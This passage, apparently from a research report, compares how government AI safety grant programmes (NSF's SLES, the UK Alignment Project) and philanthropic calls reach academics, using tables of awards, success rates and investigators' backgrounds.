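| 2023 | Virginia | Autonomous vehicles | Stress-test driving software | Broad |
| 2023 | Nebraska-Lincoln; Augusta | Formal verification | Verify autonomous systems that use neural networks | Broad |
| 2023 | UCLA; Illinois | Generative AI | Check and enforce constraints on AI output | Doubtful |
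| 2024 | Georgia Tech (Kyriakos Vamvoudakis) and collaborators | Control | Combine two approaches to safe learning | Broad |
| 2024 | New Hampshire (Momotaz Begum, Sajay Arthanat, Dain LaRoche) | Robotics | Teach care robots safe behaviour from demonstrations | Broad |
| 2024 | Illinois (Han Zhao, Tong Zhang) | Machine learning | Reduce false and inconsistent answers from language models | Doubtful |

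Only the Harvard project is clearly narrow under this rule. Its title refers to generative AI safety in both the "near and long term", and its researchers want theoretical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour. The long-term part of the work might still be small.

The project at UCLA and Illinois is harder to classify. NSF's summary says it will help align AI systems with human values, which sounds narrow, but the summary also lists bias, discrimination and unexpected failures, which people worry about in much less capable systems. The Illinois project on language models has a component called "Alignment Safety", which Adams describes as making a model's answers fit the user's objectives and, above all, avoiding false or misleading information. A method that did this well might help with more dangerous systems, but the harms the investigators mention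 are wrong medical advice and inaccurate news.

Li's project is doubtful for a different reason. NSF's summary does not mention general AI. It describes algorithms that recognise data unlike the data a system normally receives, so that the system can cope with a changing environment. This is safety in the broad sense, and the project would count as broad here if a specialist had not singled Li out.

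If all three doubtful projects were narrow, 4 of the 14 would be narrow. The 2024 awards on the list total about $2.7 million, roughly a quarter of what NSF had planned to spend that year, so the real proportion of narrow projects could be higher or lower.

### Is this research relevant to general AI?

In late 2023, two people gave very different answers about whom NSF had funded, in the comments on an online review of alignment research. The reviewer had left out most of NSF's projects, explaining that, of the people NSF had funded, only Sharon Li seemed to him to be doing work relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. He invited others to correct him.

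A commenter who had read the project abstracts thought most were potentially relevant. He argued that the sharp line between AGI safety and the safety of present systems was controversial, and mentioned the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as someone who did not accept it. He also thought Open Philanthropy's staff had taken part in the evaluation and would not have chosen many irrelevant projects.

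That last argument is mistaken, because the philanthropies' staff could only observe NSF's review. Open Philanthropy's involvement is some evidence that it liked the call, but not that it liked the winners.

The commenter's other points are more reasonable. A monitor that detects when a robot is in an unfamiliar situation might lead to one that detects when a language model is in one. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, so a method that adds guarantees to it might be useful well beyond robots. If "potentially relevant" means only that some ideas could transfer, most of the projects probably qualify.

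But this standard is easy to meet. Many methods for verifying controllers require a precise description of what the system must never do, such as cross a boundary or hit a pedestrian, and nobody has an equally precise description of deception or seeking power. The methods can also require a lot more computation as a system gets larger, and a language model is much larger than the neural network that steers a small car. Someone who thinks these obstacles are fundamental will agree with the review, while someone who expects researchers to overcome them will be closer to the commenter's view.

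The two men were also judging different things. The author was talking about people, whose reputations depend mostly on what they had already published, while the commenter was talking about projects that had only just started. If SLES had persuaded a professor to change direction, the professor's earlier papers would not have shown it. But the commenter was relying on abstracts, which applicants write to fit the call. Neither gave a detailed assessment of individual projects, so the exchange is better evidence that informed people disagreed than that either of them was right.

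### Were the winners relabelling old work?

A good test would compare each winner's papers from the three years before the award with the proposed project, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. NSF's announcement does not describe anyone's earlier research, and the university articles mostly describe the winners' plans. Job titles, biographies, courses and collaborators do give some idea of a few investigators' research backgrounds.

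| Investigators | Established field | Sign of earlier safety work | Distance from field to project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vamvoudakis | Control theory and reinforcement learning | Biography lists safe autonomy as an area of expertise | Very short |
| Hovakimyan and colleagues | Mechanical and electrical engineering; computer science | None documented, but two of the three had worked together before | Probably short |
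| Matni and Pappas | Robotics | None documented | Probably short |
| Zhao and Zhang | Machine learning | University already had a course on trustworthy machine learning that they planned to strengthen | Short to moderate |
| Li | Machine learning | Review author considered her work relevant to AGI | Probably short |
| Begum and colleagues | Robot learning, technology for older people and exercise science | None documented | Moderate for Begum; unclear for the others |

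None of these signs shows that a piece of safety research was done in the three years before an award. Vamvoudakis's biography, for example, doesn't give the date he began working on safe autonomy. "None documented" is also weak evidence that someone was new to safety, because a person writing a short news article about a grant has little reason to list old papers.

Vamvoudakis's project comes closest to what a sceptic would expect. According to its abstract on CPS-VO, the project will use tools from control theory, multi-agent autonomy and formal methods, and his biography lists control theory, game theory and safe autonomy among his areas of expertise. The abstract also borrows heavily from the call. A 31-word sentence about the limits of testing a system on a fixed set of examples is identical to NSF's except that "complex" replaces "high-stakes". The stated goal of ensuring safety "with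 high levels of confidence" also comes from the call.

This fits the definition of relabelling quite well, since the abstract describes familiar methods in NSF's words. But the full proposal had far more room to explain what was new, and an abstract can't show whether Vamvoudakis would have done the project without SLES.

NSF wanted precise guarantees for learning systems in uncertain environments, and control theorists work on this. Their projects are accurately labelled as AI safety in the broad sense. They only seem mislabelled to someone who expected the programme to fund AI safety in the narrow sense, and NSF's call did not limit it to that. The sceptics of 2022 were right that much of the money would go to academics in related fields, but that does not mean those academics misdescribed their work.

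Hovakimyan's team is designing a system that NSF calls "Data-enabled Simplex". The name refers to an older idea in control engineering, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over whenever a more advanced one is about to do something unsafe. Extending the idea to systems that learn may be a real advance, but a control engineer would hardly have to change fields to do it. Xiaofeng Wang, her collaborator at the University of South Carolina, used to be a postdoc in her laboratory, so the grant did not bring the two together. Shenlong Wang, a computer scientist, may have been a newer collaborator.

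Hovakimyan's reaction gives some support to the idea that an agency's name attracts established academics. She is tenured and holds a named professorship, yet she told Tucker that the award was "very prestigious" and seems to have valued the recognition. But people tend to be generous about a grant they have just won, and she was not comparing NSF with a foundation.

The case for redirection is stronger for the work on language models. Zhao and Zhang want to measure false and inconsistent answers automatically, using optimal transport, which can measure how far apart two probability distributions are. They were already experts in machine learning, though, and the subject was attracting much attention by 2024, so they might well have moved towards it without SLES. They told Adams that they planned to apply to NSF again after the grant. This hints at reach, because they were considering an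 agency as their next funder, though they may also have been open to others.

Begum's project is the most promising example of a change of subject in the broad sense. Her field is learning from demonstration, in which a robot learns a task by imitating a person. Her team wants robots to help older people with tasks such as turning off the stove or cleaning up the breakfast table. Begum wrote in her slides that a policy learned by imitation "has no notion of safety", and her team is trying to give it one. If her earlier research was mostly about getting robots to complete tasks, SLES gave her a reason to study how they could do so without hurting anyone.

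Her two co-investigators are further from AI safety than anyone else on the list. Sajay Arthanat works on technology for older people, and Dain LaRoche is an exercise scientist. Neither seems likely to have found a foundation's call for research on AI alignment. But they are probably there to contribute what they already know about ageing and movement, so they could be essential to the project without changing what they study.

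## Who applied to Britain's Alignment Project?

Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries sent more than 800 applications to the Alignment Project, and 60 projects won funding. The winners include economists and physicists at well-known universities, as well as people who already worked on AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute, which runs the fund, does not seem to have published a breakdown of the applicants by discipline or experience, so nearly all the evidence about newcomers comes from a few winners.

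### The backers

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Unlike SLES, the fund was about AI safety in the narrow sense. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute asked how to stop AI systems from doing things that threaten "our collective security" even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try.

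The institute had nine partners at the launch, and six more had joined by February 2026.

| Type | At the launch | Joined later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public and partly public bodies | Canadian AI Safety Institute; CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation; UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the research councils; the Advanced Research and Invention Agency | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
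| Companies | Amazon Web Services (AWS); Anthropic | OpenAI; Microsoft |
| Philanthropic and venture funders | Schmidt Sciences; Halcyon Futures; Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; Sympatico Ventures; Renaissance Philanthropy |

By then the fund had grown to £27 million, as the government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total. The other partners' shares don't seem to be public, so it is unclear how much came from British taxpayers. If the 60 projects receive all £27 million, they will get an average of £450,000 each. The institute had planned a second round for summer 2026, but now says on its website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme is unlikely this year.

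### Whose name attracted the applicants?

The project had so many backers that it is hard to know whether the government's name attracted anyone. An academic might have applied because of Anthropic's involvement, or because AWS was offering up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. A theoretical computer scientist might have trusted the fund because the Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser was on its advisory board. The money was also attractive. Grants could reach £1 million, and the fund started with £15 million, or about $20 million. By comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent roughly $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

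OpenAI and Microsoft are easier to rule out as a draw for applicants, because applications closed on 10 September 2025, about five months before the government announced that the two companies had joined.

The institute also differs from NSF as an agency. It says it operates "like a startup" inside government, and its technical staff include senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Academics who wanted a conventional funder's approval might have cared more about UKRI's name than the institute's, and those who distrusted the AI safety community might not have seen the institute as independent of it.

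The Alignment Project's partners had more power than SLES's philanthropies, which could only observe NSF's review. Each funder could score applications by its own criteria, and funders other than the institute could set different terms for their grants. Companies that applied might receive venture capital in exchange for shares.

Universities and institutes credited different funders when they announced their awards. ELLIS Institute Tübingen named Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as the source of its grant (*ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety*). Stanford MS&E named the AI Security Institute (*MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*). Amii (2026), a research institute in Alberta, credited CIFAR's programme first and mentioned the AI Security Institute as the leader of a wider coalition. Brooks (2026) reports that four Canadian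 projects will each receive $165,000 for a year, with a possible second year (*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

These announcements came after the awards. All applicants had to use the British government's grants portal, so they must at least have known that a government was running the competition. To find out how much this mattered, the institute would have had to advertise the same grants under different names or ask applicants why they applied.

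### More than 800 applications

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the main figures. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. Because it received more than 800 applications, the following rates are maximums:

- Shortlisted: 101 ÷ 800 = 12.6%
- Funded: 60 ÷ 800 = 7.5%

About 59% of shortlisted proposals won. Most applicants therefore failed at the first stage, before anyone asked them for a full proposal.

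The large number of applications is not a count of academics, because companies and non-profits could also apply. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), one person could also submit several distinct proposals. Applying was much easier than for SLES. The first stage required up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what the project would deliver and when, and 200 on the budget, instead of a 15-page project description. Applicants had six weeks to write this, so someone with only a mild interest in alignment could easily have applied.

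A short first stage helps a call reach more academics, because those who aren't sure a project fits can find out with little effort. It also makes the number of applications a poor measure of commitment. The people behind the 740 or more unsuccessful applications may still have learned something, as in the Swiss competition that Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin studied, though probably less than they would have from writing a full proposal.

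The application form asked for a link to the applicant's ORCID, Google Scholar or LinkedIn profile, and for up to five earlier outputs relevant to the proposal. The institute could use these to estimate how many applicants had worked on alignment before, and whether newcomers were less likely to win. For example, if newcomers sent half of 800 applications and won 20 of the 60 grants, their success rate would be 5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. A list of winners would include the newcomers' 20 successful proposals but not the 380 that were rejected.

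The form would be less useful for measuring reach. Applicants had to declare money they had secured from other sources, but the published list included no question about which other funders they had approached. Without an extra survey, even the institute may not know how many applicants had already approached Open Philanthropy or another foundation, let alone how many would have done so if the Alignment Project had not existed.

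Slightly more information is available about redirection. The institute told applicants to explain why their organisation needed its money to do the research, but applicants had little reason to admit that they would do the work anyway. For its separate Challenge Fund, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the institute explicitly asked for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". The published criteria for the Alignment Project contain no such requirement.

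### Help for newcomers, and its limits

The institute tried to attract people from outside the field. It welcomed applicants who were "just beginning to explore" alignment, and told them that the problem needed researchers who might never have considered it. At the launch, Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences said the aims were to speed up the work of leading alignment researchers and to "attract brilliant minds from other fields".

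The research agenda was part of this effort. *Our priority research areas* divided alignment into questions for particular disciplines because the UK AI Security Institute wanted the best people in many fields to contribute. It advised readers to skip to their own subject. An economist could therefore begin with a problem in economics without first learning the AI safety community's vocabulary. This is close to the help that academics wanted in AI Safety Support's survey.

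Shortlisted applicants also got a research sponsor, an expert the institute chose to suit the proposal. The timetable gave them four weeks to work together, though the institute told applicants that three weeks was typical. Sponsors could suggest changes to the scope, methods and budget, and would check the application before submission. A separate panel then judged it, so that sponsors would not assess proposals they had helped to write.

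This support could make up for a newcomer's lack of contacts, and it might also reduce relabelling. If a professor has only added the word "alignment" to an old project, a sponsor has several weeks to notice and suggest a better question. NSF offered nothing similar in SLES.

However, the sponsors also reviewed the first-stage applications, and applicants who failed at that stage received no individual feedback. At least 87% of applications therefore never got this help, which newcomers could get only after writing a convincing outline on their own.

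Some of the rules favoured people with experience. Every proposal had to pass all five criteria, including whether the team had the necessary expertise and track record. When someone asked whether career changers could apply, the institute replied that evidence of successful work "in the field" was important and that approval was less likely without it. "The field" could have meant the applicant's own discipline, which would be no obstacle to a distinguished economist, or alignment, which would contradict the invitation to beginners. The grants also did not cover training, because the institute expected teams to have the skills they needed already.

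The projects were also short. The institute recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly and 6 to 24 months for projects in the fund generally. SLES grants could last three or four years. The shorter length made it less risky for a professor to try a new subject, and presumably brought in some people who would not have signed up for three years. But a professor can finish a six-month project without giving up any other work.

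### What the winners had worked on

Nobody seems to have published a count of the newcomers among the winners. A simple way to make one would be to take the institute's full list of winners and look up what each lead investigator had published before the call opened on 30 July 2025. Anyone with no earlier paper on preventing or controlling misaligned behaviour in AI systems would count as new.

A rougher estimate is possible for 11 projects that the institute, CIFAR or the winners' employers have described. For example, *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), from Smolin's employer, the Toulouse School of Economics, announces his project with fellow economist Piotr Dworczak. The table lists a project's leaders as not new if these descriptions present AI safety as their regular work. It lists them as probably new if their main discipline is outside AI and statistics and the descriptions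 mention no earlier safety work. The rest are unclear, mostly because people in AI and statistics could easily have done safety work that a short announcement doesn't mention.

| Leaders | Field | Project | New to alignment? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LawZero | AI safety non-profit | Build an AI system that is safe by design | No |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping | AI safety and security | Study models that can tell when they are being tested | No |
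| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | Economics | Design rules, incentives and memory for AI systems | Probably |
| Alex Smolin, Piotr Dworczak | Economics | Design interactions between people and AI | Probably |
| Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli | Physics | Make the results of training more predictable | Probably, for Silverstein |
| Yonatan Kahn | Physics | Use simulated physics data to study how models learn | Probably |
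| Benjamin Van Roy | Management science and engineering | Model how training can produce a dangerous, misaligned system | Unclear |
| John Duchi, with Ramesh Johari and Van Roy | Statistics and engineering | Find out what data agents need to reflect honest human preferences | Unclear |
| Zhijing Jin | AI | Use game theory to guarantee the safety of groups of AI agents | Unclear |
| Linglong Kong | Statistics | Test whether corrective training is a reliable safeguard | Unclear |
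| Bei Jiang | Statistics | Estimate the risk of very rare failures | Unclear |

Four of the 11 projects probably had a leader who was new to alignment. If all the unclear cases were new as well, the total would be nine, giving a range of 36% to 82%. This range is not a reliable estimate for all 60 projects, because the institute picked three of these examples to show how varied the winners were, and universities choose which awards to publicise. Still, the examples suggest that the fund reached at least a few people from outside the field.

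Bergemann and Morris are the best candidates for both reach and redirection. They hold named professorships in economics at Yale and MIT, so they hardly needed a safety grant to establish themselves. Their project uses tools from mechanism design and information design, which deal with how rules, incentives and information affect people's decisions. One part models how an AI system adapts to a user's preferences over time. The other part is about memory. Developers can make an AI system forget something on purpose, which might let them influence its behaviour in ways that don't work on people.

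The tools come from economics, but the question about memory is new. Economists who study only people have little reason to ask what happens when a designer can erase a participant's memory. The project, at least as described, is therefore more than existing economics relabelled as AI safety. Still, the two economists might have become interested in AI without the grant, as many others have.

The case of Silverstein and Ganguli is less clear. They are working on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca had already developed a different method, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test the method at a larger scale, including whether a change to the model's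 design makes training faster and improves performance. The researchers will then examine whether the method can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions and towards more complex, aligned ones.

Only this last step is clearly about alignment. A sceptic could say that the grant pays Silverstein, a physicist, to continue developing her own optimiser, which might help companies build stronger models whether or not it made them safer. Even so, she might never have tested her method on alignment without the grant. The published summary doesn't give the share of the budget for each part.

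Kahn's project raises a similar question. He will create training data from simulated high-energy physics, so that researchers know the true values behind the data and can check whether a model has learned them. This could help researchers understand AI, but Brooks's description doesn't mention misalignment. Van Roy, by contrast, wants to explain mathematically how training could produce a system that poses a catastrophic risk. If he had not worked on alignment before, his project would be a stronger example of redirection than Kahn's.

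The winners who were already in the field are easier to classify. LawZero is a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, an AI professor who is also on the fund's advisory board. The institute told applicants that it would take conflicts of interest into account. LawZero's system will have one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them, and the researchers will train the checker to have as little agency as possible. Andriushchenko leads a group in Tübingen called AI Safety and Alignment. The grant will pay for five researchers to work full time for two years.

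In 2022, Larks predicted that good safety researchers would stay with philanthropists rather than turn to NSF. These awards are some evidence against extending that prediction to government agencies in general. Larks's worries about slow decisions and inexpert reviewers applied less here because the institute employed alignment researchers and planned to tell applicants its decision within about ten weeks of the first deadline. But the features that attract specialists to a government fund also increase its overlap with philanthropic funders, which reduces its reach.

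### A comparison with the Systemic Safety grants

The UK AI Security Institute worked with research councils on its first grant scheme, which covered a broader subject than the Alignment Project. The Systemic Safety grants were meant to make society more resilient to risks from AI in areas such as health care and finance. The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports more than 300 applications, of which 82 were shortlisted and 20 won up to £200,000 each. The success rate was at most 6.7%, close to the Alignment Project's.

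The selection was more like ordinary academic peer review. Two parts of UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, led the assessment. More than 150 outside reviewers helped draw up the shortlist, an expert panel judged it, and the institute made the final choice. The announcement named no philanthropic or company backers, so these applications are somewhat better evidence that academics will apply for AI safety money from the government alone.

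Universities led 17 of the 20 winning projects, and many of the subjects were far from alignment. Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London studied how workplaces could deal with AI risks, and a team at Ulster University looked at AI in judicial decision-making. Some of the projects hardly count as AI safety even in the broad sense, since they are about how people and institutions cope with AI rather than how to make the systems dependable. A few were closer to AI safety in the narrow sense, such as Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang's work at Oxford on how AI should make hard choices.

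The two schemes differed in subject, grant size, date and method of selection, so the extra 500 applications to the Alignment Project don't show that philanthropists or companies attracted more people. Some people may have applied to both. The institute encouraged unsuccessful Systemic Safety applicants to try the Alignment Project, and said they could use their previous application. If all of the roughly 280 failed Systemic Safety applications had been resubmitted, they would have made up about a third of the Alignment Project's 800.

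For any that did, the institute has both proposals, so it could check whether the researcher had designed a new project about misaligned AI or only reworded the old one.

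## Which academics do direct philanthropic grants reach?

Philanthropists were paying established academics to work on AI safety eight years before NSF announced its first SLES awards. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, ran a grant competition that attracted about 300 applications. The winners included computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon, Oregon State and Stanford. So at least some mainstream academics will apply for safety grants that no government agency sponsors.

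The number of such people is much less clear. Funders usually announce their winners but say little about who applied, and only one seems to have published a review of what its academic grantees did with the money.

### The 2015 competition

Elon Musk donated $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in January 2015, and the institute planned to grant about $6 million of it in a first round. Applicants requested about $100 million, according to the institute's *AI grant results* (2015), and the institute invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, announced that 37 teams would share about $7 million over three years. These teams made up just over 12% of applicants and received about 7% of the total requested.

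Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of the $7 million when it saw that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the competition as the first to explicitly seek mainstream academic work on AI safety. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon won money to make AI systems explain their decisions to people. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State proposed to make systems more robust by detecting anomalies, and Stefano Ermon of Stanford worked on how systems handle uncertainty.

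These subjects are close to the ones NSF chose in 2023. Sharon Li's SLES project, for example, is also about recognising unfamiliar data. Academics could therefore get philanthropic money for safety work in the broad sense long before SLES existed.

The competition also funded people already in the AI safety community. Open Philanthropy later counted eight grants to people or organisations in effective altruism that would probably have pursued similar projects anyway. Two more went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and to its summer programme. If these are ten separate grants, they make up 27% of the total.

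Some academics applied and then withdrew. The institute limited overheads to 15%, and some applicants weren't sure whether they had to negotiate this with their universities. It also told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to win. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were thinking of withdrawing because the possible grant hardly justified the work of applying. They stayed in, but some applicants with strong proposals from leading institutions withdrew between the rounds. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why the winners included so little deep learning, the technique behind most of today's AI, but it didn't get to ask those applicants why they had withdrawn.

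The academics who withdrew had already applied to a philanthropic funder, so its name had not deterred them. If the money was the problem, a larger philanthropic grant might have kept them. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) reports that the largest award was $1.5 million, which leaves an average of about $150,000 for the other 36. Many of the projects were to run for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. A professor could take on a project of that size without giving up any other work. The average SLES award in 2023 was almost $1 million.

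### The calls of 2025 and 2026

Philanthropic grants have since become much larger. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call offered up to $5 million and included start-up money for new faculty members setting up laboratories. Schmidt Sciences, the science funder of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, opened a call in 2026. Griffin (2026), in *Schmidt Sciences Offers Up to $5M for Trustworthy AI Research*, reports that its smaller grants go up to $1 million and its larger ones range from $1 million to more than $5 million. The largest SLES grant was $1.5 million, so the agency no longer offers the largest grants.

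Open Philanthropy described its 2025 call as partly an experiment to measure demand for AI safety funding, but it does not seem to have published the number of applications or awards. Before the call, Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants there, wrote that the team had been surprised by how few excellent, ready-to-fund projects it could find. This supports Larks's 2022 claim that the field had more money than good applicants. But by late 2025 the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, said in a job advertisement (*Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*) that it had only three technical grantmakers and had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals.

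The call produced more good proposals than three people could investigate. But specialists could have sent most of them, so this doesn't show that the call reached mainstream academics. On 10 March 2025, five weeks before applications closed, Narayanan (2025) forwarded the call to an engineering mailing list at Auburn University, which is a small sign that it did reach ordinary departments. A foundation's notice can therefore circulate through the same channels as NSF's, although nobody knows how often this happens.

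Foundation staff can also approach researchers directly. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Mendel (2025) says he spends most of his time at Coefficient Giving trying to get better proposals, partly by pitching safety research to promising people. In his main example, Jason Gross asked for $10,000 for computing. Mendel encouraged him to be more ambitious, and Gross and Rajashree Agrawal ended up with a $1 million grant and a company that works on proving software correct.

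Approaching professors personally could work well with those who would never read a call, but it depends on whom the grantmakers know and what they are looking for. A 2026 Coefficient Giving post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes a shift towards recruiting people to found new projects, and says the funder closed one of its open calls to make time for this. Founders of new organisations are rarely tenured professors who want to keep their jobs, so the shift might make Coefficient Giving less useful to mainstream academics even as its spending grows. Its technical safety grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, but no published figure gives the universities' share.

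Schmidt Sciences has focused more on academics. Its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects averaging about $370,000 each, plus computing from the Center for AI Safety and free access to OpenAI's models. The recipients included Yoshua Bengio; Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, who sits on OpenAI's board; and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton (not the sender of the Auburn email). Two computer science professors at the University of Illinois also won grants, according to *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences* (Adams, 2025).

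Arvind Narayanan's book *AI Snake Oil* criticises exaggerated claims about AI, so he is not a typical member of the AI safety community. His grant suggests that academics who are sceptical of that community will still take philanthropic money for safety research, at least from a funder with a general scientific reputation. Supporters of agency calls often contrast the agency with funders linked to effective altruism, but a professor who dislikes those funders could also apply to Schmidt Sciences.

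Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund through their joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, with help from several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who received over $5 million in total. Only four were universities: Caltech, Morgan State, Illinois and Toronto. The others were companies and non-profits, including specialist safety organisations such as Apollo Research and FAR.AI.

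### How the calls compare

The table compares these calls with SLES and the Alignment Project. A dash means the funder does not seem to have published the figure. Average grant size is the total divided by the number of awards.

| Call | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Share of awards to universities | Size of grant | Time to decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | About 300 | 37 | About 12% | – | Average $190,000 | 6 weeks from full proposal |
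| AI Safety Fund, latest cohort | Over 100 | 11 | Under 11% | 36% | Average over $450,000 | – |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2025 | – | 27 | – | – | Average $370,000 | – |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | – | – | – | – | Usually $50,000 to $5 million | 2 months from full proposal (planned) |
| SLES, first round, 2023 | – | 11 | – | 100% | Average $990,000 | 5 months from deadline to announcement |
| Alignment Project, first round | Over 800 | 60 | Under 7.5% | – | Average up to £450,000 | 5 months from first deadline to announcement |

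The two agency calls look slower partly because their times are measured differently. The agency figures run from the first deadline to the public announcement (31 October 2023 for NSF's SLES call), though winners may have heard earlier. The philanthropic figures start at the full proposal and leave out the earlier round.

Universities won every SLES award in the first round and about a third of the AI Safety Fund's. NSF did not let companies apply, whereas at least two companies won money from the AI Safety Fund. Companies and non-profits also have a lot of expertise in some of the fund's subjects, such as cybersecurity. The difference in shares therefore does not show that NSF is three times as attractive to academics.

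The success rates are hard to compare for similar reasons. SLES required a full proposal and was open only to American organisations, while the Alignment Project had a short first stage and drew applications from 42 countries. More applicants will lower a success rate even if the call is no better at attracting any particular professor.

Public interest in AI also grew greatly between the calls, so even an identical call would probably have drawn very different applicants in each year. The 2015 competition took place more than seven years before ChatGPT's release, when very few academics worked on AI safety and almost any computer science professor who applied would have been a newcomer. Without wide public interest, the competition had Musk's fame to attract applicants. NSF published the SLES call three months after ChatGPT's release. By 2025, when the Alignment Project opened, a professor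 could hardly avoid hearing about AI safety.

The two most comparable calls are Open Philanthropy's 2025 call and the Alignment Project. Both were about AI safety in the narrow sense and asked for a short outline first, and the Alignment Project opened less than four months after Open Philanthropy's call stopped taking ordinary applications. If both funders counted the applicants who had no earlier safety papers, comparing the results would help show whether the British government's name attracts newcomers. The comparison would be imperfect because the Alignment Project also had company backers, and academics rejected by Open Philanthropy could have applied to it next.

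The programmes also share funders. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the 2015 competition and SLES. Schmidt Sciences runs its own calls and backs the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project.

Philanthropy had some influence on NSF even before SLES. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that Hector Munoz-Avila, an NSF programme director, contacted the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, partly because of an open letter on AI research that the institute had organised. Russell, who had won a grant in the institute's competition, argued that an NSF call for research on systems that monitor themselves should include language similar to the institute's call. Open Philanthropy did not know whether the competition had prompted the contact. If philanthropists' early grants and letters helped make the subject acceptable to NSF, they are partly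 responsible for an agency call's later success with academics.

### Do the same people win both kinds of grant?

One test of an agency call's reach is whether its winners already had philanthropic money for safety research. Nobody seems to have published a full comparison of call winners and philanthropic grantees, but a partial one is possible using the names that funders and universities have announced.

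Eight people are known or apparent leaders of SLES projects. Seven appeared in the account of the programme's awards: Sharon Li, Dinesh Jayaraman, Nikolai Matni, Naira Hovakimyan, Kyriakos Vamvoudakis, Momotaz Begum and Han Zhao. The eighth is Tianyi Zhang of Purdue University, whose 2024 project on testing and repairing self-driving car software is listed on CPS-VO.

None of the eight is among nine winners whom Open Philanthropy named from the 2015 competition or the five Schmidt Sciences recipients named above. (Sharon Li of Wisconsin and Bo Li of Illinois are different people.) But those 14 names account for at most 14 of the 64 projects the two programmes funded, so this check could easily have missed someone.

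Funding to the same institution is weak evidence that these programs reach the same academics. The University of Illinois has received money from SLES, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund, but it is a large university, and the known SLES investigators there are not the two Schmidt recipients, Daniel Kang and Bo Li. However, NSF's announcement doesn't name the investigators on the university's joint project with UCLA, so Kang or Li could be among them.

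The 11 Alignment Project projects described earlier can serve as a sample. Of their named leaders, only Bengio is also among the 14 philanthropic recipients. Schmidt Sciences named him as a recipient in February 2025, a year before his non-profit, LawZero, won its British grant, so the Alignment Project did not introduce him to safety funding. Zhijing Jin may be another match, because her project on groups of AI agents resembles the AI Safety Fund's Toronto project on how sanctions regulate groups of language models. But the Frontier Model Forum lists only institutions, so the similar subject is the only link. Schmidt Sciences also notes that Kolter, one of its grantees, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board.

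A thorough search would also have to deal with gaps in the public lists. Open Philanthropy files its grants under the organisation that receives the money, so it recorded $59,400 for the InterACT Lab, a robotics group at Berkeley, under the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate non-profit. FAR.AI says in *Grantmaking* that it has $12 million from Open Philanthropy to pass on to academics and independent researchers nominated by established experts. A search of only Open Philanthropy's own list might miss one recipient, Nicholas Tomlin of UC Berkeley.

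Some grants are not public. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of funders on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts 226 public AI safety grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025 but notes that the total for non-public grants is unknown.

A researcher who received a foundation grant before the agency award was already willing to take philanthropic money. A foundation grant that came afterwards is harder to interpret. The agency award might have led the researcher into the field and brought them to the foundation's attention, as supporters of these calls hope. Or the researcher might have gone to the foundation even without the agency award.

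A missing name is weaker evidence still, because foundations don't publish the names of people they turn down. Suppose that a complete search found none of the eight SLES leaders on a foundation's list, and that the foundation funds one applicant in ten. If all eight had applied once, with independent and equal chances, the probability that they would all have failed is:

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

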